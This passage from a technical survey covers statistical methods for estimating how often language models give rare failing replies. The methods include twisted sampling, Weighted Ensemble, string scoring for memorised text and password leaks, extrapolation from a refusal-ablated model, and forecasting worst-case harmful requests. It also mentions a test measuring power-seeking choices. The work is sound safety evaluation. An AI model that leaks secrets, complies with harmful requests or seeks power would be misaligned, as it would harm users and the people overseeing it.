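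The logarithm of the estimate, however, is too low on average. Suppose a run is equally likely to give half the true value or one and a half times it. The estimates average to the true value, but the average of their logarithms corresponds to a value 13% lower. If any run gives zero, the average logarithm is minus infinity. A tester with several runs should therefore average the estimates rather than their logarithms.

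### Good and bad twists on the two-branch example

In the two-branch example, the target model opens with a refusal 99.9% of the time and an agreement 0.1% of the time. The reply then fails with probability 0.00001 after a refusal and 0.5 after an agreement, so $\pi(c)$ is about 0.00051. If the tester knows $V$ exactly at every token and also uses it to choose the tokens, the first average weight is 0.00051 and all later ones are 1, so every run gives the right answer, even with a single reply.

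Copying alone achieves less. Suppose the target model writes 1,000 replies, and the sampler uses the exact twist once, after the first token, to choose which ones to copy. If one reply opens with an agreement, it gets a weight of 0.5 and each refusal gets 0.00001. The average weight is 0.00051, and about 980 of the next 1,000 replies are copies of the agreement. Roughly half of those copies fail, and the estimate is about 0.0005. But 37% of runs contain no agreement and almost always give zero, because copying can't supply an opening that the model hasn't written. A run with two agreements gives about 0.001. Zhao and colleagues also warn that sampling from the original model may take many replies, even with good learned twists.

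The gain is much larger when the improbability is spread over the text. Suppose a failure requires six choices in a row, each with probability 0.1, so that $\pi(c)$ is one in a million. Of 1,000 replies, about 100 make the first choice. An accurate twist fills the population with copies of those 100, then about 100 of the copies make the second choice, and so on. The relative error is about 23%, and direct sampling would need 18.5 million replies to match that error.

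In the two-branch example, a poor twist might rate refusals correctly at 0.00001 but agreements at only 0.000001, perhaps because agreements open politely. If one of the 1,000 replies is an agreement, it gets a tenth of a copy on average, so it usually disappears after its first token and cannot return later in the run. About 94% of runs give an estimate of zero. In about 5%, an agreement survives and fails, and the estimate is around 0.01, which is 20 times too high. In the remaining 1%, a refusal fails. The estimate is still correct on average over all runs, but direct sampling with 1,000 replies would be more useful because it has a 40% chance of finding a failure.

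Estimating the error from a single run is risky even when the twist is good. The roughly 490 failures in the successful run all descend from one agreement, so treating them as independent would understate the relative error, putting it below 5%. The spread between independent runs is a better guide, although a few runs can all miss the same branch.

### Learning the twist

Twist learning starts from the prefixes of failing replies. Under $q^*$, a prefix $s$ has probability $p(s \mid c)\,V(s)/\pi(c)$. Zhao and colleagues' method, contrastive twist learning, trains a network $\psi_\theta$ so that $p(s \mid c)\,\psi_\theta(s)$, scaled to sum to one, matches this distribution at every length. Training lowers the KL divergence from the first distribution to the second by moving $\theta$ in the direction

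$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim q^*}\big[\nabla_\theta \ln\psi_\theta(s)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim p\psi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \ln\psi_\theta(s)\big]$$

The first term raises the twist on prefixes of real failures, and the second lowers it on prefixes to which the current twist gives high weight. One failing reply provides a training example at every length, because the program can cut it off after any token. Zhao and colleagues chose this direction of the KL divergence because it heavily penalises a twist that gives too little weight to prefixes that lead to failure. They hoped it would prevent the early pruning seen in the example.

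Two other methods treat the task as classification. FUDGE (Yang and Klein, 2021) has the original model finish each prefix and trains a classifier to predict the verdict, so the classifier estimates $V$ directly. The SIXO objective trains a classifier to tell prefixes of failures from ordinary prefixes. With equal numbers of both, a perfect classifier's odds are $V(s)/\pi(c)$. The unknown $\pi(c)$ is a constant, so it drops out. *Foresight* points out that an estimate read directly from such a classifier would have no error bar and would be biased if the classifier were miscalibrated. Using the classifier as a twist avoids both problems. A fourth method, borrowed from reinforcement learning, penalises violations of the recursion that $V$ satisfies from one token to the next.

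All of these methods need failures to learn from, and collecting them from the target model requires direct sampling. Zhao and colleagues can also take approximate failures from the twisted sampler, weighted by the judge's verdict, but they can't learn anything until at least one reply has failed. In *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025) also found learning difficult when the desired outputs are unlikely under the original model. They therefore retrain that model repeatedly on its own output, so that it gradually produces more of the desired text. A tester who used the retrained model as a proposal would still have to weight its tokens by their probabilities under the original model.

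### Bounds from above and below

Zhao and colleagues turned the bias of the logarithm into a test of the sampler. Since $\ln\hat\pi$ is too low on average, its mean over ordinary runs is a lower bound on $\ln\pi(c)$. They obtain an upper bound from a modified run that contains one genuine failure, drawn from $q^*$. At each round of copying, the program guarantees at least one copy of the matching prefix of that failure, while the other $N-1$ replies proceed as usual. Then

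$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}\big[\ln\hat\pi\big] \le \ln\pi(c) \le \mathbb{E}_{\text{seeded}}\big[\ln\hat\pi\big]$$

The upper bound holds because seeding multiplies the probability of each possible run by $\hat\pi/\pi(c)$, so runs with high estimates become more common. In the earlier example, where the estimate is either half or one and a half times the true value, the higher estimate now occurs three quarters of the time. The average logarithm then corresponds to an estimate 14% above the true value, compared with 13% below for ordinary runs. The two bounds converge as $N$ grows, and the gap between them limits the KL divergence between the sampler's output distribution and $q^*$ in both directions.

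With the poor twist from the two-branch example, an ordinary run usually gives zero, while a run seeded with a real failure usually gives about 0.01. The tester would see from this gap that the sampler can't be trusted. The check is valuable because, as with the steered copy, samples from a proposal can't reveal the failures that the proposal misses.

The seed is hard to obtain because it has to be a random draw from the target model's own failures. A failure from a steered copy or a search for jailbreaks doesn't qualify. At a failure probability of one in a million, finding a seed takes a million replies on average. The bounds are therefore most practical for checking a sampler on moderately rare events before applying it to rarer ones. They also hold only on average, so a single run of each kind isn't conclusive.

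### Splitting by severity and splitting by position

This method and the splitting used for random inputs both multiply a series of moderate numbers to get a small one, but they divide the problem differently. Eshra and colleagues split by severity, so each stage uses complete outputs and requires a higher score than the one before. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* does the same with internal activations. Both approaches need a random walk to make the copies of the survivors differ. Sequential Monte Carlo on prefixes splits by position in the text. Its copies diverge without editing because the model continues each one separately, and the run ends when the replies do. However, it has to predict how severe an unfinished reply will become, while splitting by severity can measure the severity of the finished reply.

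If the judge returns only yes or no on finished replies, splitting by severity has no intermediate thresholds, and splitting by position is just as hard. The tester has no basis for preferring one prefix to another, so the twist is 1 until the end, all the weights are equal, and the estimate is the same as with direct sampling. Finishing each prefix several times and judging the results doesn't help much, because a prefix with a $V$ of 1 in 100,000 would need about 100,000 continuations to produce one failure.

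If finished replies have a graded score, the tester can combine the two approaches. The tester sets a threshold that one reply in ten reaches, trains a twist on those replies, and uses it to generate replies that reach a higher threshold. These become the training examples for the next twist, and the process repeats up to the failure threshold. If the tester fixes the last twist and starts a fresh run, the estimate is unbiased. The training could still go wrong if the worst replies develop differently from the moderately bad ones. For example, if mild toxicity comes from insults and severe toxicity from calm instructions, each stage would train the twist to discard the calm openings.

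### Weighted Ensemble

Liu and colleagues use Weighted Ensemble, a method from physical simulation that doesn't require training a twist. It starts $N$ replies from the target model, each with a weight of $1/N$, and pauses at chosen checkpoints to sort the prefixes into bins by their apparent chance of ending in failure. From each occupied bin, it draws about the same number of prefixes to continue, with probability proportional to their weights, and splits the bin's total weight equally among the copies. The estimate is the total weight of the failing replies.

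Suppose that 10 of 1,000 prefixes fall into a promising bin, where 10% of continuations fail, and the rest fall into a bin where none do. The promising bin has a total weight of 0.01. It gets 500 places, each with a weight of 0.00002, and about 50 of those replies fail, for an estimate of 0.001. Direct sampling would have continued each of the 10 promising prefixes only once and found one failure on average, with a relative error of about 100%. The extra continuations reduce the error to about 34%, nearly all of which comes from chance variation in the number of promising prefixes sampled.

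The estimate is unbiased however the program sorts the prefixes, because every bin keeps its total weight. The sorting does affect the variance. At checkpoint $k$, let $m_{k,b}$ be the probability that the target model's prefix falls into bin $b$, and $a_{k,b}$ the share of places that the bin receives. Liu and colleagues prove that for large $N$ the variance is approximately

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\sum_b \frac{m_{k,b}^2}{a_{k,b}}\,U_{k,b} + \sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\sum_b \frac{m_{k,b}^2}{a_{k,b}}\,H_{k,b}\right]$$

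where $K$ is the number of stretches of text between checkpoints. $U_{k,b}$ measures how unpredictably $V$ changes before the next checkpoint, and $H_{k,b}$ measures how much $V$ differs among prefixes in the same bin. A good sorting rule therefore groups prefixes with similar values of $V$. The formula also implies that the best share for a bin is proportional to $m_{k,b}\sqrt{U_{k,b}+H_{k,b}}$, so equal shares are a convenient choice but not generally the best one. A bin whose prefixes are all certain to fail needs hardly any extra replies, since their outcome is already known.

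The bins also limit the error from a misjudged prefix. With $M$ bins and equal shares, no bin's weight exceeds 1 and each has about $N/M$ places, so no reply can weigh much more than $M/N$. One failure therefore counts as at most about $M$ failures in a direct sample of the same size. In the poor-twist example, a single surviving agreement counted as ten.

Liu and colleagues sort the prefixes using either a score for the text so far or the model's internal representations. Earlier work had found that these representations can predict very early whether a reply will be safe. Reading them requires access to the model's internals, while a text score would only require the ability to continue from a prefix. They report that Weighted Ensemble made the estimates more efficient and reliable in tests that included toxic stories and both small and large models.

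A trained twist is also specific to one definition of failure. If the tester later widens the definition, the twist still favours prefixes that lead to the original failures, and the sampler may drop those that lead to the newly included ones. Liu and colleagues warn that methods with a learned proposal may fail when the definition changes. With Weighted Ensemble, the tester can apply a new definition to the stored replies and the estimate remains unbiased, because the judge's verdict plays no part in deciding which prefixes to copy.

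## Scoring chosen strings and extrapolating from weaker models

The samplers described so far can count a failing reply only after producing it. If a tester can write down a failing reply in advance, the model's token probabilities give that reply's exact probability, however small. If weaker versions of the model fail often, the tester can also measure their failure rates and extrapolate to the target model.

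### The probability of a given string

Computing $p(x \mid c)$ takes one pass of the model over the prompt and the chosen string. Researchers call this teacher forcing, because the model receives the chosen tokens instead of its own. Scoring a reply with probability $10^{-20}$ takes no more computation than scoring an equally long one with probability 0.01.

If $F$ is a set of distinct complete replies that all count as failures, then

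$$\sum_{x \in F} p(x \mid c) \le \pi(c)$$

A complete reply includes the symbol that ends it. The tester can also score an unfinished string if every possible continuation of it would be a failure. The list must then be prefix-free, meaning no string on it is the beginning of another, or the tester will count some replies twice.

Suppose that a model has instructions to keep the password "heron42" secret, and that any reply containing the password is a failure. The tester scores four openings:

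| Opening of the reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| heron42 | 2 in a million |
| The password is heron42 | 5 in a million |
| The password is heron42, but | 1 in a million |
| Sure, it's heron42 | 1 in a million |

Every reply that starts with the third opening also starts with the second, so the third adds no probability to the total. The probabilities of the other three sum to 8 in a million, and $\pi(c)$ is at least that. Direct sampling would need about 12.5 million replies to estimate a probability of this size with 10% relative error.

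The true probability may be much higher than this lower bound. Suppose the model can also leak the password after an apology, in 100,000 wordings with an average probability of $10^{-8}$ each. These wordings add 1 in 1,000 to the total, so the bound is more than 100 times too low. The bound may also undercount the listed openings, because the same text can usually be split into tokens in several ways and one pass scores only one split. For an open-ended failure such as harmful advice, a list of strings will probably capture almost none of the probability.

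### Reproducing training text

Scoring is most useful when a failure can be worded in only one or a few ways. One example is word-for-word reproduction of training text, which matters if the text is private or copyrighted. The usual test, discoverable extraction, gives the model the start of a training passage and checks whether greedy decoding produces the rest.

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, score the rest of the passage instead. They use the first 50 tokens as the prompt and the next 50 as the target string. If the target has probability $p_z$, then seeing it at least once with probability $P$ takes

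$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-P)}{\ln(1-p_z)}$$

independent samples. In one of their examples, the model Pythia 12B produces the target with probability 16.2%, so 17 attempts give a 95% chance of seeing it. Greedy decoding misses this passage because the 37th token of the target is the model's second choice, although every other token is its first. Hayes and colleagues also checked the formula against 1,000 sampled continuations for each of 250 passages, and the two agreed.

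Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of 10,000 Enron email passages from Pythia 2.8B, while unlimited sampling would extract up to 9.04%. The rate levels off as the number of samples grows, presumably because top-k sampling with $k = 40$ gives the remaining passages zero probability. But the greedy rate can overstate the risk from someone with few attempts. It takes about 169 samples per passage before 1.3% of the passages each have a 99.9% chance of appearing at least once.

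Greedy decoding can also rank models wrongly. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B but a lower rate under repeated sampling. Hayes and colleagues suggest scoring harmful strings in the same way. Jones and colleagues use a fixed string as a proxy in their 2025 forecasts for many prompts.

### Passages that come out slightly altered

A model can output memorised text in many slightly different forms. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a passage from *The Great Gatsby* that Llama 1 13B reproduces exactly with probability 0.143. Versions within five token edits of the original have a combined probability of at least 0.716. Scoring them all is infeasible, since more than $10^{12}$ strings lie within two substitutions of a 50-token target.

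They search for the likely strings with beam search. At each step, the program extends each of the 20 most probable beginnings with its 40 most probable next tokens and keeps the 20 most probable of the resulting 800. At the last token it keeps all 800, discards those too far from the original, and adds up the exact probabilities of the rest. The sum is a lower bound on the total probability of such strings, and computing it takes about as much computation as sampling 20 replies. Direct sampling would need about 100,000 replies to reliably estimate a probability of 0.001, the minimum they count as extraction. They take this threshold from *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025).

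The search works because a 50-token string with a probability of 0.001 must mostly follow the model's first choices. Any other token has a probability of at most one half, and $0.5^{10}$ is already below 0.001, so the string can depart from the first choice at most nine times. The bound can still be zero if the search drops every near match along the way.

The near matches matter more in larger models. For Llama 2 70B, 1,606 passages of the novel reached the threshold only when Cooper and colleagues included near matches. Of these, 1,289 had an exact-match probability of zero under top-k sampling. The near matches typically differed from the original text by something as small as a space after a dash.

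### Probabilities too small to matter in use

Scoring can measure probabilities that no one could ever check by sampling. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, compare books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with later books by the same authors. After they removed quotations from older texts, the most probable 50-token passages in the later books had probabilities between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$, depending on the book. They treat a higher score in the matching older book as evidence of memorisation. (They keep only the power of ten and round it up, because rounding in the computer's arithmetic makes the digits unreliable.)

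By this standard, the model has memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book has at least a 95% chance of appearing verbatim within 100,000 attempts per passage. A passage with a probability of $10^{-21}$ would need about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts to have a 95% chance of appearing, which at 1,000 attempts per second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. A score can therefore be good evidence of what the model learned even when no user will ever see the failure it measures.

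A model may guess a short string that it hasn't memorized. OLMo 2 32B completed 7.54% of 10-token targets from Wikipedia passages in its training data, but it also completed about 1.84% of those from articles written after training ended. Even when the probability of producing a string is computed exactly, it may be unclear whether the model memorized the string or guessed it.

### Searching from the most likely reply down

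*BEAVER* applies scoring to any deterministic judge and adds an upper bound. Its algorithm repeatedly takes the most probable unresolved string. If the string is unfinished, one pass of the model gives the probability of every next token, and the algorithm adds the extended strings to the unresolved ones. If the string is finished, the judge classifies it. The total probability of the failures found so far is a lower bound on $\pi(c)$, and one minus the total probability of the acceptable replies found so far is an upper bound.

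The tests covered five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and used adversarial prompts and replies of at most 16 or 32 tokens. On toxicity, the algorithm proved a failure rate above 10% for up to 7.6 times as many prompts as a baseline that added up the probabilities of distinct sampled replies.

The upper bound is much less useful for rare failures. For Qwen3-4B on the toxicity prompts, the average lower and upper bounds on the failure probability are 9% and 32%. Proving that $\pi(c)$ is below one in a million requires resolving all but a millionth of the total probability. The tested version sets aside up to 1% of a string's probability each time it extends the string, and the number of strings to resolve grows quickly with the length of the reply.

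### Events defined by tokens and their order

Some failures can be worded in too many ways to list but are easy to define by their tokens, such as the appearance of a forbidden word. *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Boyd, Showalter and colleagues, 2022) handles these by specifying which tokens are allowed at each position. For a forbidden token $a$ to first appear at position 3, positions 1 and 2 may contain any token except $a$, and position 3 must contain $a$.

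Other events are combinations of mutually exclusive patterns of this kind. The probability that $a$ appears within 30 tokens is the sum of the probabilities that it first appears at each position from 1 through 30. For "$a$ before $b$", each pattern excludes both tokens until $a$ appears. For "exactly two occurrences of $a$", there is one pattern for each pair of positions.

Boyd and colleagues then use importance sampling with a proposal that draws each token from the target model's distribution restricted to the allowed set. Let $A_k$ be the allowed set at position $k$, and $m_k$ the total probability that the target model gives to it after the tokens drawn so far. Each allowed token becomes $1/m_k$ times as likely, so the importance weight of a finished string of $K$ tokens is

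$$w(x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} m_k, \qquad m_k = \sum_{v \in A_k} p(v \mid c, x_{<k})$$

Every draw satisfies the pattern, whereas a direct sample usually would not and would add nothing to the estimate. The average weight estimates the pattern's probability. If the model gives $a$ a probability of 0.01 at position 1, 0.02 at position 2 and 0.0001 at position 3, the weight is $0.99 \times 0.98 \times 0.0001$, or about 1 in 10,000.

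The weights can't exceed 1, so $\mathbb{E}_q[w^2] \le \mathbb{E}_q[w]$ and the variance is never higher than with direct sampling. But the proposal uses only one token of lookahead. If $a$ is likely only after some rare phrase, few draws will contain the phrase, and those few will have most of the weight. In the experiments, the advantage over direct sampling shrank as the number of tokens grew.

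Boyd and colleagues also tried using beam search to find the most probable matching strings and adding up their probabilities. With GPT-2, four-token patterns and a budget of roughly 1,000 model calls, the median error was 82% for beam search and 13% for importance sampling. Raising the temperature of a smaller model spread the probability over more strings, which made beam search worse and sampling better. This helps explain why beam search suits memorised passages, where a few strings have most of the probability.

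A hybrid method did best on the four smaller datasets, which included shopping histories and Shakespeare's plays. It adds up the probabilities of the most likely strings exactly and estimates the rest with importance sampling.

### Extending a line from a weaker model

Whether a reply gives harmful help usually depends on its meaning, which no pattern of allowed tokens can capture. Pernice and Aranguri's 2026 post *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* estimates the rate of harmful replies without scoring strings or sampling from the target model. Like Wu and Hilton's activation extrapolation, the method infers the rate of rare events from common ones, but it extrapolates across a series of models.

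The target is Qwen 3 4B, and the weaker model is an "abliterated" version of it with the refusal direction removed. At every token, the program runs both models on the text so far and mixes their logits:

$$z_\alpha = \alpha\, z_{\text{target}} + (1-\alpha)\, z_{\text{weak}}$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the mixture is the target, and at $\alpha = 0$ it is the weaker model. Pernice and Aranguri observed that the logarithm of the compliance rate is roughly linear in $\alpha$ as long as the rate isn't close to 1. They call their method Logit Path Extrapolation, and it runs as follows for each prompt:

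1. Start at $\alpha = 0.95$ and move towards 0 in steps of 0.05, sampling 10 replies at each value, until at least half of them comply.
2. Move back towards 1, sampling between 13 and 100 replies at each value, until none of them complies.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of the compliance rates below 50%, and extend it to $\alpha = 1$.

If fewer than two values of $\alpha$ yield a compliant reply, the method returns $10^{-6}$. This happened for fewer than 1 in 100 prompts on average.

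A one-token example suggests why a line might fit. Suppose the first token determines whether a model refuses or agrees, and the target agrees with probability 0.001 and the weaker model with probability 0.9. Mixing the logits makes the log odds of agreement exactly linear in $\alpha$. When agreement is rare, its odds and probability are nearly equal, so the log probability is nearly linear too. The mixture agrees 8.7% of the time at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.97% at $\alpha = 0.75$. A line through the log probabilities at these two points predicts a probability of 0.00107 for the target, at $\alpha = 1$, which is 7% too high.

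Real replies involve many choices, and the extrapolated line can be badly wrong if there is more than one route to failure. Suppose the log probability of one route falls linearly with $\alpha$, so that its probability is 32% at $\alpha = 0.5$, 1% at 0.6 and 1 in 100 million at 1. A second route, unrelated to refusal, has a probability of 1 in 100,000 at every $\alpha$. With 100 replies per point, the tester will almost certainly see only the first route and report 1 in 100 million, a thousand times too low.

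Random error can also be large, because extending a line magnifies the error in its slope. For example, suppose the true line runs from 50% at $\alpha = 0.6$ to 1 in 10,000 at $\alpha = 1$, and a line is fitted to 100 replies at each of 0.6, 0.65, 0.7 and 0.75. The prediction at $\alpha = 1$ then has a standard error of about 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five. Most of this error comes from the point at 0.75, where only about two replies comply. Weighting the points by their precision would reduce the factor to about three. By comparison, 400 samples taken directly at $\alpha = 1$ would almost always contain no replies that comply.

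### Where the factor of 30 comes from

Pernice and Aranguri started with 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark and kept those that got no compliant reply from the target in 100 tries. They split these into two groups: those with at least one reply in 100,000 that a language model judged compliant, and those with none. They measured how well each method's estimates separated the groups using the AUROC, which is the probability that a random request from the first group gets a higher estimate than a random one from the second, with ties counting as half.

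Direct sampling needed up to 30 times as many replies to reach the same AUROC. The factor was 20 with 100 replies at every $\alpha$, and 28 with 10 replies per $\alpha$ for the search and 100 for the fit. Varying the number of replies used for the fit raised the factor to 30.

The factor therefore describes how well the method ranks requests. If every estimate were 1,000 times too high, the AUROC would be the same. Pernice and Aranguri compare predicted and measured rates in plots for individual requests, which is some evidence of accuracy, but the post gives no average error. The two groups are also imperfect, since a request with a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 has a 37% chance of being placed in the group with no failures. The test also can't confirm estimates near one in a million.

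Computation falls by a smaller factor than the number of replies, because both models have to run for every token of an interpolated reply. If the two models need the same computation per token, using 30 times fewer replies cuts model computation by a factor of about 15.

The method also beat importance sampling, but that comparison used the fully abliterated model as the proposal for whole replies. The result doesn't show that extrapolation would beat the tuned proposals of Angell and colleagues, which stay closer to the target.

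### Three kinds of guarantee

| Method | Guarantee | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring strings | Never exceeds $\pi(c)$ | May be far too low |
| Importance sampling | Correct on average if the proposal can produce every failure | Huge weights that most samples miss |
| Extrapolation | None | The line may not hold near the target |

More computation helps each method differently. Scoring more strings can only raise the lower bound, and drawing more weighted samples brings the estimate closer to $\pi(c)$, though this can be slow. Sampling more replies for the extrapolation makes the fitted line more precise but doesn't remove the error if the true relation isn't log-linear. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that this relation is empirical and may not hold in other settings, and that the method needs a second model in which the failure is more common.

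The tester can use the guarantees to check an extrapolated estimate. If the estimate is 1 in 100 million but the target gives a single failing string a probability of 1 in a million, the estimate is certainly too low. The interpolated replies provide another check. Generating them already requires the target's logits at every token, so the tester can calculate their importance weights with almost no extra computation and see whether the weighted estimate agrees with the extrapolated one, although both could miss the same way of failing.

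Scoring and direct sampling together can bound $\pi(c)$ from both sides. In the password example, the scored openings give a lower bound of 8 in a million. If 100,000 sampled replies contain no leak, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 30 in a million.

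## From one prompt to a population of prompts

Bounds on $\pi(c)$ apply to a single prompt, but a public service receives millions of different ones. Its joint failure rate is the average of $\pi(c)$ over all of them, so a tester needs a sample of prompts as well as samples of replies. *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models* (2024) expresses the overall risk of a model $M$ as a similar average over users $U$, conversations $C$ and outputs $o$:

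$$\text{Risk}(M) = \sum_{U,C,o} P(U)\,P(C \mid U,M)\,P(o \mid C,U,M)\,\text{Harm}(o)$$

If harm is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and one distribution $D$ covers both the users and what they write, this is the joint failure rate. In the longer formula, the conversation depends on the model, because people write different things to a model that answers differently. A new model can therefore change the prompts as well as the replies.

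### How many replies per prompt

Suppose a tester draws $m$ prompts from $D$, samples $k$ replies to each, and reports the overall share of failures, $\hat\mu$, as an estimate of the joint failure rate $\mu$. For a prompt with failure probability $\pi$, the share of failures among its $k$ replies has mean $\pi$ and variance $\pi(1-\pi)/k$. The law of total variance adds the variance of the means to the average of the variances, and averaging over $m$ independent prompts divides the sum by $m$:

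$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\pi)}{m} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\pi(1-\pi)]}{mk}$$

More prompts reduce both terms, but more replies per prompt reduce only the last one. If the tester can afford $N = mk$ replies in total, the variance is

$$\frac{k\,\mathrm{Var}(\pi) + \mathbb{E}[\pi(1-\pi)]}{N} = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{N}\big[1 + (k-1)\rho\big], \qquad \rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\pi)}{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

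This is smallest at $k = 1$, so one reply per prompt is best for estimating the mean. Repeats do no damage for Model B, which fails equally often on every prompt and has $\rho = 0$. For Model A, which always fails on its bad prompts and never on the others, $\rho = 1$ and repeats are worthless. (The calculation is standard in the design of experiments, a literature that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, uses to help researchers quantify the precision of their evaluations.)

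For a case in between, suppose 1% of prompts have a failure probability of 10% and the rest never fail. The joint failure rate is 1 in 1,000. With 100,000 replies, the relative error depends heavily on how the tester divides them:

| Prompts | Replies to each | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 33% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100% |

In the last row, the sample has a 37% chance of containing no risky prompt. Importance sampling for each prompt wouldn't help much, because it reduces only the error from sampling replies. Even if the tester knew $\pi(c)$ exactly for 1,000 prompts, the relative error of the mean would still be 31%.

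One reply per prompt stops being the best choice when new prompts are expensive. If a prompt costs $a$ and a reply costs $b$, the best number of replies per prompt is about

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{a}{b} \cdot \frac{\mathbb{E}[\pi(1-\pi)]}{\mathrm{Var}(\pi)}}$$

In the example, a prompt that costs as much as 100 replies should get about 30 of them.

Repeats are also the only way to learn how $\pi$ varies across prompts, since we can't distinguish Model A from Model B with one reply per prompt. If a prompt fails $f$ times in $k \ge 2$ replies, then $f(f-1)/(k(k-1))$ is an unbiased estimate of its $\pi^2$. We can estimate the variance of $\pi$ by averaging these values over prompts and subtracting $\mu^2$.

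When failures are rare, most repeats are wasted on prompts that never fail. Sampling one reply to every prompt and then repeating only the prompts that failed takes fewer replies. A new reply to one of those prompts fails with probability $\mathbb{E}[\pi^2]/\mu$, which is 10% in the example. In that example, 100,000 replies would produce about 100 failures, and sampling ten more replies to each of those prompts would increase the total number of replies by only 1%.

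### The average prompt and the worst one

A model can have a low average failure rate across prompts and still fail often on some of them. We can compare Model B with a Model E that fails half the time on 1 prompt in 100,000 and one time in a million on all the others.

| | Model B | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| Joint failure rate | 100 in a million | 6 in a million |
| Failure probability of the worst prompt | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 |
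| Average attempts needed with the worst prompt | 10,000 | 2 |

Ordinary users would see about 17 times fewer failures from Model E. But anyone who finds one of its bad prompts can get a failure in two attempts on average.

The relevant number depends on how people use the model. If each of $n$ independently drawn prompts gets one reply, the chance of at least one failure is $1-(1-\mu)^n$, which depends only on $n$ and the mean $\mu$. The worst prompt's failure probability matters when people can repeat a prompt or choose it deliberately.

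The worst prompt's failure probability is also harder to measure, because it depends on how many prompts one draws. A test with 1,000 prompts has only a 1% chance of including one of Model E's bad prompts, so the highest failure probability it finds will probably be one in a million. But a service that receives a million prompts will get about ten bad ones.

### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

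Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how bad the worst prompt will be in a set much larger than the one they test. They call $\pi(c)$ the prompt's elicitation probability. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that a fraction $1/n$ of prompts reach or exceed. They use $Q(n)$ as the forecast for the worst of $n$ prompts. A test with 1,000 prompts gives a direct estimate of $Q(100)$, but $Q(100{,}000)$ must be extrapolated.

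They rely on extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes, and Jones and colleagues assume that the Gumbel shape applies to the score

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln \pi)$$

which rises with $\pi$. For a Gumbel tail, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score is roughly a straight line, $a\psi + b$, with negative $a$. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share to $1/n$ and solving for the probability gives

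$$-\ln Q(n) = e^{b/a}\,n^{1/a}$$

(The paper's solution for the score has the wrong sign on $b$.)

For example, suppose 1 prompt in 100 has a failure probability of at least 1 in 1,000,000, and 1 prompt in 1,000 has a failure probability of at least 1 in 10,000. Then $-\ln Q$ falls from 13.8 to 9.2 as $n$ rises from 100 to 1,000. This is a factor of 1.5, and on the line $-\ln Q$ falls by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in $n$. The forecast failure probability is therefore 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

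To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues needed elicitation probabilities for many prompts. They had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Sampling thousands of replies to each request would have taken too much computation, so they mostly used a proxy, the probability that the model outputs one fixed sentence of instructions. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both.

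The method uses 100, 500 or 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a log-normal distribution fitted to all the scores. For the average to be that high, the 28% of forecasts outside a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. This favours the method because underestimates are the dangerous errors.

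Its advantage was larger in estimating the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold. Here the proxy was the probability of a revealing keyword, given the words before it in the fixed sentence. The method's average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the log-normal fit.

The fixed sentence's probability is a weak stand-in for $\pi(c)$, though. It is only a lower bound on the chance of harmful instructions, and the gap can vary between prompts, so the prompt most likely to produce that sentence may not be the riskiest. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 10,000 requests and 100 to 500 sampled replies to each, and looked for the keyword anywhere in the reply. Their forecasts for the worst request were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude. In 75% of cases, they also correctly predicted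 whether the highest probability would exceed one half. These results are encouraging, but 100 replies are too few to measure a probability far below 1%, so the test provides little evidence about very rare failures.

Repeated sampling also introduces a selection error, because the largest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. If 10,000 prompts all have a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 and each gets 100 replies, there is a 78% chance that at least one prompt fails three or more times, giving it an estimated failure probability of 3% or more. Sampling fresh replies to the prompts with the highest estimates would reveal the error.

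To test less adversarial use, Jones and colleagues varied the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, and measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose a power-seeking or similar action in multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts for the worst system prompt were off by an average of 0.06 orders of magnitude. The average error was 0.19 orders of magnitude on questions where no system prompt in the test set made the bad choice more likely than not, which are the cases where a developer would need a forecast.

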